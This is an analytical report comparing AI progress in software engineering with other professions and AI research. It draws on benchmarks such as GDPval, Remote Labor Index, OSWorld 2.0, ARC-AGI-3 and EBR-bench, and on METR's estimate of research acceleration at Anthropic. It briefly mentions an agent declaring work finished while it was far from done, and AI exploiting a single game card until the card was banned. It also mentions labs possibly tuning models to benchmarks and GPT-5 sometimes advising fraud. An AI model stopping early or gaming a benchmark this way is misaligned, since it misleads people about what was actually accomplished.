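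They did much worse on a separate AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. Greenblatt found that they were poor at thinking of good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how much effort each deserved. They spent most of their time on small adjustments.

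In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a reader proposed another reason for the agents' success on the software projects. The reader argued that such projects are easy to divide and delegate, so a huge team of people who knew little about the whole could also do them. The reader expected less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate. Both explanations fit the two projects, but Greenblatt did not name the projects, so other researchers cannot examine the code to decide which explanation is right.

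Factory, a software company, saw the same tendency to stop early. Its *What it takes for coding agents to complete large software tasks* describes the company's agent, Droid, trying to rebuild gdal, a program for processing maps and satellite images. Working as a single agent, Droid wrote 17,000 lines of solid code that reproduced only 36 percent of the program's behaviour. It had time and money left but stopped because it judged that it had finished.

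People already used Bun, a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, when AI ported it to the language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives the time as a week and contrasts the port with leading models' weak attempts at original research.

The port took 11 days and averaged almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. The engineer must have relied mainly on tests and on comparing the new program with the old one. A port suits this approach because the old program already shows how the new one should behave. This port was also easier than MirrorCode in one respect, because the AI could read the code it was replacing.

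AI can therefore complete some whole projects that would take a professional weeks or months, if an existing program or a good set of tests defines success. It does this faster than any human team could. When a project needs somebody to choose its direction, AI still produces a lot of work but is worse than a competent professional at deciding which work to do.

### More code than finished software

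Studies disagree on whether this ability makes working developers faster. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to speed them up. Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, describes one in which developers with an AI assistant finished a standard task about 56 percent faster, and less experienced developers gained the most.

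The two results are compatible. Developers who have worked on a project for years know things about it that an AI assistant has to discover, while everyone starts a standard exercise with little special knowledge. METR's trial used tools that are now old. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty included no effect. Many developers avoided submitting tasks they would not want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably understated the benefit.

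Counts of developers' output show larger changes. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others review, had reached 2.09 times their baseline. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised releases, the published versions of software, by only 30 percent.

Downloads did not increase as much as releases. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, note that Demirer and colleagues also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no corresponding rise in total use. Some of the extra software may be useful to only a few people, or may compete for the same users.

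A simple calculation shows how a large gain in coding can shrink to a small gain in releases. Suppose that writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 percent. If everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so developers can produce about 30 percent more releases. Demirer and colleagues measured activity and not speed, so the 36 percent is only an illustration. Developers may also put more changes into each release, or publish on a fixed schedule. The low figure for releases is therefore not proof that AI's code is bad.

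### The rest of the engineer's job

Software engineers spend much of their time on work other than writing code. Alenezi draws on two older arguments about why this work is hard. Fred Brooks argued that much of the difficulty of software comes from the problem it has to solve, so no tool for writing it could make engineers ten times as productive. Peter Naur argued that a project's most lasting asset is its developers' shared understanding of the problem and the solution, which fades when they leave. Both arguments predate AI that can write whole programs, and neither shows that AI could not acquire that understanding.

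An engineer first has to learn what the software is for, including things the customer knows but never thinks to mention. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software and noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, even though the program had passed its numerical tests. A programmer without training in physics could also have missed the error, so the weakness is not unique to AI, but the project needed someone who knew what a correct answer meant.

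Review takes time because other people have to understand and trust a change before they accept it. Alenezi summarises a 2025 study of 456,535 pull requests from five coding agents, which found that projects accepted them less often than pull requests from human developers. The agents could write and submit code much faster than people, but much of it never became part of the software. Later agents may do better, but even good changes add to reviewers' work when there are many more of them.

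Software needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Each change has to fit the existing code, so careless work slows later changes. Malo and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which an early gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity. Most coding benchmarks don't measure these later problems because they end when the first version passes.

Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark that follows a program through several stages, with 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. It measures whether the code still works and how much unnecessary code accumulates. On the strictest of its three measures of success, GPT-6 Astra had the best result among the leading entries, passing 16.33 percent of checkpoints. The same entry scored 69.39 percent on a measure of core behaviour. Agents can thus keep a program's main functions working fairly often, but they seldom get everything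 right as the program grows.

AI still does the full job of a software engineer less well than a working professional. It is weakest at understanding unstated needs, choosing priorities and keeping a system in good order, and people still supervise most of the projects in which it does well. The size of the gap is uncertain because none of these studies gave an AI system responsibility for a product over a year and compared it with a human team.

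The evidence on the Coding-first view is therefore mixed. AI became very good at writing specified code while it was still weak at much other work. But an engineer's remaining tasks resemble those of a lawyer or a manager, who must also find out what a client needs and judge work that can't be tested automatically. If AI learns to do these tasks well, it may do so in several professions at about the same time.

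## Professional tasks, computer use and unfamiliar games

Before 2025, there was almost no direct way to check whether AI was catching up in professions other than programming. Two tests published in autumn 2025 compared AI with people who do paid work on computers. In one, professionals compared AI's work with another professional's, and the best models came close to matching the humans. In the other, evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's work, and even the best models almost always failed.

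### Judged blind against a professional

OpenAI built the first test, *GDPval*, to cover jobs across the American economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work was at least 60 percent digital. An older model, GPT-4o, classified each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital. The 44 selected occupations include software developers, industrial engineers and concierges.

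OpenAI then hired people with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations to write 1,320 tasks based on their work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work a professional produced, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides.

The published results come from 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. For each comparison, a grader from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. This took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, giving nine verdicts per model on each task. The main score is the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

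The human standard is therefore an experienced professional, but the judgements are not very precise. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Because ties count as successes, a score of 50 percent is slightly below equality. If a fifth of comparisons between two equally good professionals ended in ties, each would score 60 percent.

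Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6 percent. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as just over half of the tasks in the first version of their paper and later corrected it to just under half. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* gives 38.8 percent for GPT-5 and 12.4 percent for GPT-4o. A competitor's model beat OpenAI's own, which is a point in the test's favour.

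In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9 percent of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3 percent. The professional's work was better than GPT-5.5's in the other 15.1 percent. Unless about 70 percent or more of the comparisons were ties, GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost, which means the best AI had passed experienced professionals on tasks of this kind.

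### Software developers and the other occupations

The launch results by occupation allow a direct comparison between programming and other work. Gizmodo lists Opus 4.1's best and worst occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders preferred the work of both Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to that of human software developers more than half the time.

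| Occupation | Claude Opus 4.1's wins and ties, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Counter and rental clerks | 81 percent |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | 76 percent |
| Software developers | More than 50 percent, at most 76 percent |
| All 44 occupations | 47.6 percent |
| Industrial engineers | 17 percent |
| Film and video editors | 17 percent |
| Audio and video technicians | 2 percent |

Software developers were among the occupations in which AI did best, but they did not rank first. Opus 4.1 scored between about 2 and 28 percentage points higher in software than in the average occupation. GPT-5, which had a lower average, scored at least 11 points higher in software than its average. Sales managers were also near the top, while pharmacists and financial managers were near the bottom.

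These rankings depend on very few tasks. Each occupation has five tasks with nine verdicts on each, or 45 verdicts per model, so the audio and video technicians' 2 percent is a single verdict. A different set of five tasks might have moved an occupation a long way up or down.

Opus 4.1's win rate also varied by file type. It was 14 percent for plain text and 48 percent for PowerPoint files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different occupations produce different types of file. Some of the differences between occupations may therefore reflect how well a model formats documents, and some of the differences between file types may reflect the occupations that produce them.

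Opus 4.1 scored at most 76 percent on software tasks in September 2025. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 averaged 80.3 percent across all 44 occupations. If OpenAI graded both sets of results in the same way, the average across occupations reached software's September 2025 level within about seven months.

AI could still be far behind in some occupations despite its overall score of 84.9 percent. If it had won or tied every comparison in 36 of the 44 occupations, it could have scored only 17 percent in each of the other eight. The real spread is probably smaller, but the overall score does not show whether industrial engineers or film editors are among the occupations where AI caught up.

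### What a win on GDPval leaves out

GDPval tasks state what the professional wants and supply the material needed to do it. To test how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also won less often on longer tasks.

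GPT-5's work was often still usable when it lost to a professional's. Other experts reviewed a sample of these losses and most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent of the losses bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23 percent, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version.

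A professional also has to find out whether the work is good, which takes time. The 220 tasks took people an average of 404 minutes, and checking a model's attempt took 109 minutes. Suppose a professional lets the model try once and does the task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the checking time, w is the chance that the result is good enough and H is the time the task takes by hand. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes and w was 0.39, so the total was about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. With GPT-5.5's score and the other numbers unchanged, the total would be about 175 minutes, a saving of 57 percent. This is a large saving, but it is well short of replacing the professional, and the formula ignores the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the professional fails to notice.

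### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the second test from whole projects that freelancers had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

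An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work passes, so the human standard is a working freelancer whose work met the brief. The evaluators agreed on 94.4 percent of verdicts, a much higher rate than among GDPval's graders, probably because most of the AI's failures were obvious.

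The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5 percent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1 percent, GPT-5 1.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8 percent. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, about 1.2 percent, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper work.

Many failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketch, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent. Some deliverables had more than one fault.

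Agents matched or beat freelancers on only a few jobs, which included sound effects and audio mixing, logos and advertisements, written reports, collecting data from websites, and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues think AI can easily make simple web charts when they require only code, but note that such jobs are a small part of remote work. Agents did badly at web development and games when they had to look at the result and judge it.

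This is only a weak test of the Coding-first view, because Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming that runs behind a website, which evaluators could not easily inspect on their platform. An index that included it might have shown a clear lead for programming. The order of fields can also vary between tests. Audio work was one of the areas where agents succeeded here, but on GDPval, Opus 4.1 did worst at the work of audio and video technicians.

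These rates describe agents from October 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. They are also not enough to tell whether AI performance on freelance work is catching up with its performance on software. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally came closer to completing projects than older ones, even when both failed.

### Why the two tests disagree

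GPT-5 scored 38.8 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index. On both tests, graders compared its work with a professional's. Because the model was the same, the difference must come mostly from the tasks or the grading.

Freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks, but on the median figures, this explains only part of the fall to 1.7 percent. The median project took 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for the median GDPval task. If a project were 2.3 GDPval tasks in a row, and an agent had to succeed at all of them, GPT-5 would complete about 11 percent of projects (0.388^2.3). Using average lengths would give a lower figure, because some projects are very long.

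The type of work probably explains much of the rest. Most GDPval tasks involve producing office documents, which language models are good at. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects with much more design, video and three-dimensional modelling, partly because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing. In these projects, an agent has to see what is wrong with its own work.

Projects also differ in how much a partial failure matters. A report with one weak section may still be better than a colleague's, but a client who orders an animated film will not accept one with the last seven minutes missing, however good the rest is.

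The two results therefore do not conflict. AI reached professional quality in well-specified office tasks within months of doing so in comparable software tasks, but it was still far from completing most visual and design projects. The choice between the Coding-first and Same-time views depends heavily on which group of jobs is more typical of the economy, and neither test shows which group that is.

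### Using a computer through its screen

Many office jobs involve moving information between programs that an AI cannot reach through code, so it has to look at the screen, click and type. METR's 2025 comparison found that AI's ability to do this was about two years behind its ability at software tasks.

AI has since passed the human standard on short tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks in the original OSWorld, and people who did not know the software succeeded on about 72 percent of them. In April 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 78.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. The margin over people is small and the revision makes the comparison inexact, but the best score a year earlier was a little over 40 percent.

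*OSWorld 2.0* replaced these short tasks with 108 complete workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. An agent has to carry information from one program to another, use specialised software and keep track of earlier records until the final document is ready. When the test was released in June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6 percent of the workflows.

Researchers also report partial scores, which can be much higher than full-completion scores. An agent that always got nine of a workflow's ten required results right would have a partial score of 90 percent and a full-completion score of zero. An employer who has to find the missing result might save little time, so full completion is closer to the standard human workers have to meet.

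OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken nearly twice as long. OpenAI describes these figures as scores, which may include partial credit, so they do not show that full completion rose from 20.6 to 72.6 percent in three months.

Around April 2025, AI could complete about half of the METR software tasks that take people 1.6 hours. In June 2026, agents still completed far fewer than half of the computer workflows, which take people a median of 1.6 hours, so computer use was more than 14 months behind. If Astra's 72.6 percent counts only full completions, agents had passed 50 percent on the workflows by September 2026 and the lag was at most about 17 months, shorter than METR's figure of two years. If it includes partial credit, the lag may not have shrunk.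 Neither reading shows that AI had reached human level, because people's median time on the workflows doesn't measure how often people complete them.

An agent can also turn computer use into programming. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that can click and type like the main official entries but can also run commands and scripts on the same computer. A person might copy 200 records between two programs by hand, while such an agent could write a script to do it. This is a legitimate way to finish the job, and it means progress in programming can also help with office work. But a good score doesn't show that the agent can operate software that can't be scripted.

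### Games without instructions

Programming agents can draw on an enormous amount of existing code, so some researchers test how quickly AI learns in settings its training data cannot have covered.

The ARC-AGI tests began in 2019 with abstract puzzles on coloured grids. A player sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. More than 400 untrained people helped check that humans could solve every puzzle in the second version. The human standard in these tests is therefore much closer to an average person's ability than to an expert's.

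The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small interactive worlds, much like simple video games. A player has to explore each world, discover the goal, remember what happened and plan what to do (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number people take, to measure how efficiently the AI learns.

People can solve all of these worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score at release, 0.50 percent. The same model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, so AI could do long programming jobs while failing at games that ordinary people learn by playing.

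The gap closed quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Both figures are from the foundation. It tested Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and considers this the fair way to compare companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's method of managing what the model keeps in memory.

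Greg Kamradt of the foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, said Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and called this effectively human-level performance. His figure fits the 99.9 percent result much better than the 62.7 percent one. Whether AI has matched people on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on whether the memory method counts as part of the AI. It does for someone using the finished product, but the standard harness better shows how much the models themselves improved between March and September.

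The foundation deliberately designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so the original gap was probably larger than it would have been on an ordinary activity chosen without that aim.

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests learning over a longer period. The AI plays Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that each run has eight practice playthroughs and two scored ones. The final score is the better of those two, out of 21 objectives. The AI is given the rules but has to discover the objectives. It can write notes, its only reliable way to keep specific information through a long run.

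At first the notes hardly helped. When Epoch AI introduced the test in July 2026, the models' scores stayed roughly flat no matter how many times they played, and were far below an expert's.

Epoch AI then paid 15 people with varying gaming experience to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. It offered them a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI", and a larger one for reaching 15, which it labelled expert performance. The best player reached all 21.

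By autumn, leading models scored above the median human player on average, and occasionally as high as the best human player. Epoch AI attributes the change to the release of GPT-6 Astra. At first, Astra relied heavily on one card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI banned the card in September for later AI runs. The humans had played before the ban, so the comparison is now somewhat unfair to AI.

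A high score could come from better initial play rather than learning. To separate the two, Epoch AI also tested models without practice, giving them only the two playthroughs that count. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, the gain from practice had been indistinguishable from zero or negative. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that the restrictions on memory may still hide some of the models' ability to learn.

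AI is also improving at better-known games. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that leading models won more than 90 percent of games at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire and its sequel, and up to 20 percent at the hardest. A few months earlier they could barely win at all.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench support a version of the Same-time view that allows for a noticeable gap between fields. In early 2026, AI's ability to learn unfamiliar games lagged well behind its programming ability, but the gap shrank within months. These results are weaker evidence about learning at work, because a new employee learns over months from colleagues and customers, whereas a run of ten games is much shorter and the AI can start again after each mistake.

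### The jobs that tests barely reach

GDPval covers the widest range of occupations of these tests, but it includes only 44 of the 831 in the data OpenAI chose from. These 44 are economically important, since their workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but they exclude jobs that are mostly physical. Within the chosen jobs, OpenAI also left out tasks that need much unwritten knowledge, private information, specialised company software or communication with other people. Mazeika and colleagues likewise left out tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team.

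Gizmodo mentions a nursing care plan as one of GDPval's tasks, but writing the plan is a small part of looking after a patient. A nurse also has to examine the patient, notice if the patient gets worse and give treatment. An AI might write excellent care plans without being able to do any of these things.

Management appears more often. OpenAI's list of occupations includes property managers, administrative services managers and supervisors of police officers, but the tests still measure what these people write. Transformer describes a task in which the AI prepares a report for a police chief about buying new rifles. Nobody tested whether the AI could settle a dispute between two officers or decide which of them to promote.

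Five tasks also cannot represent a varied occupation. Transformer gives the example of recreation workers. A summer camp director may spend the day organising activities and equipment, while a recreation worker in a city community centre mostly schedules rooms and does paperwork. AI could reach human level in one of these jobs long before the other.

Newer tests cover more fields but still have this problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* describes one such test, Agents' Last Exam, which has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional specialties. Like the earlier tests, it grades the files that an agent produces.

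As with METR's time horizons, the choice of tasks may make AI's abilities in different fields look closer together than they are across all intellectual work. The Same-time view might look weaker if tests of AI in nursing and management were as good as those in programming.

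## The pace of AI research compared with the value of AI elsewhere

Spending on AI covers more kinds of work than tests do, because people pay for AI in any job where they find it useful. In his 2022 comment, Christiano expected that when AI was doubling the pace of AI research, technically similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. His median was about $1 trillion a year.

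If the Coding-first view is right, AI could double the pace of research while it is still of little use to lawyers or accountants, and its value outside research might be only a few billion dollars. If the Same-time view is right, systems that help so much with research can also do a great deal of other work, and people would very likely pay for it.

Christiano also proposed measuring the pace by how quickly AI systems improve on standard benchmarks. He did not define value, or say whether code that AI writes for a bank counts as value in another field. His wording seems to include such code because it isn't AI research, but it is still programming. AI could fulfil the forecast by earning a trillion dollars from software alone, without catching up in any other profession, so a fair test of the two views has to count coding separately.

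### Code shares and the work that Claude leads

AI writes most of the new code at some of the companies that build it. Google has put the share at 75 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

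These shares don't measure how much time AI saves. Suppose an engineer spends ten minutes asking Claude for a function and checking it, when typing it would have taken twelve. Claude's share of the code goes up, but the engineer saves only two minutes. Output per person is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

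In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no human takes part. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that AI "leads" the work at AL4. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

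Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26 percent took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74).

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. In *Where's the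 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam read the trend in OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat.

### Why faster coding speeds up research by less

As with software releases, a large gain in coding can shrink to a much smaller gain overall. If coding is 40 percent of the work of AI research, and AI makes only that part ten times as fast, the work takes

0.6 + 0.4 / 10 = 0.64

of the original time, so research goes 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

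However, once coding is ten times as fast, research as a whole doubles in speed if the other 60 percent of the work goes only about 1.3 times as fast. AI could therefore double the pace of research while being far better at code than at anything else researchers do, provided that it helps a little with the rest.

Anthropic has run into this limit, with human review becoming a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. Agents there spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22 percent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 percent the previous autumn.

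The calculation assumes that extra code cannot make up for a shortage of anything else. Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code makes this assumption unlikely. A reader of Kwa's note explained that if researchers spent half their time on other work, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that researchers now use much more code for each unit of other work.

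Researchers might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. One common formula in economics allows for such trade-offs by keeping the share of time spent on each activity fixed. If coding takes 40 percent of the time, eight times as much code would multiply research output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. All the models Kwa considers imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher produces.

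That conclusion depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If Claude writes longer code, or if engineers now build tools they once would have thought not worth the effort, the gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a formula between these two. His model also has tasks that only humans can do, but plentiful work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others. Using his estimate of how much it makes up, automating 40 percent of research tasks with unlimited computing power could speed up research by at most about 3.7 times, compared with 1.7 times under Amdahl's law. There is a bottleneck in both cases, but its size depends on how much plentiful work can make up for scarce work, which researchers have barely measured.

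### Research beyond the code

Anthropic's own tests suggest that Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

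Agents also did well on the more open problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the performance of the weak model and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

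Claude's judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Some of this difference is inevitable because Anthropic chose the moments by how well the researcher had done. Still, a model that can improve on researchers' mistakes but rarely on their good decisions is not ready to run a research programme.

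Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

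Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But the pattern matches what Greenblatt saw in his AI research task, where agents worked tirelessly but made bad choices. A post on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argues that most evaluations miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Epoch AI likewise points out that fine-tuning a small model, a typical benchmark task, is very different from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion for success. David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded in October 2026 that AI could not yet automate AI research.

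### Whether the pace has doubled

AI can speed up research without running it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its models' progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card (technical document) for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7 times.

METR then published a higher estimate, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of measure Christiano had proposed. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae explains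 that METR's figure is higher than the system card's because METR included unreleased models.

Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

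The 1.4 figure matters because Christiano was writing about AI research in general, not about one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR considered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores misleading.

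The index may also be weighted towards coding. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, but guesses that it contains more agentic and coding tasks. If so, some of the apparent acceleration could come from coding improving faster than other skills. METR warns that the tasks are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later gain look larger.

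Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Christiano's condition also requires that AI be the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, and if it made them 11 percent faster then, the pace in October was about double what it would have been without AI. METR's figures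 are far too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic meets the condition.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the average estimate among users of Anthropic's best internal model was around 12 times. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the size and framing of the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report.

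Working faster is different from producing more value, so METR (2026) asked about the two separately in another survey. For example, a researcher who builds a rarely used dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster but has added little that the team wanted.

A faster pace of AI research would not necessarily keep rising by itself. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) and Tadepalli have both modelled the feedback from better AI to faster research. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI is quick enough both to take over more research tasks and to get more work out of each computer chip. He estimates that each doubling of total research effort slightly more than doubles the work a fixed stock of chips can do, which is just enough. The uncertainty is large, and progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of his simulations.

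His estimate of how fast AI takes over tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks with checkable results. If AI is learning research judgement more slowly than coding, the estimate is too high. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking.

### What AI earns outside research

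Most published revenue figures for AI companies are annualised, meaning they are a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12 or a recent quarter's multiplied by four. When revenue is growing quickly, the annualised figure is much higher than the company's revenue over the past year.

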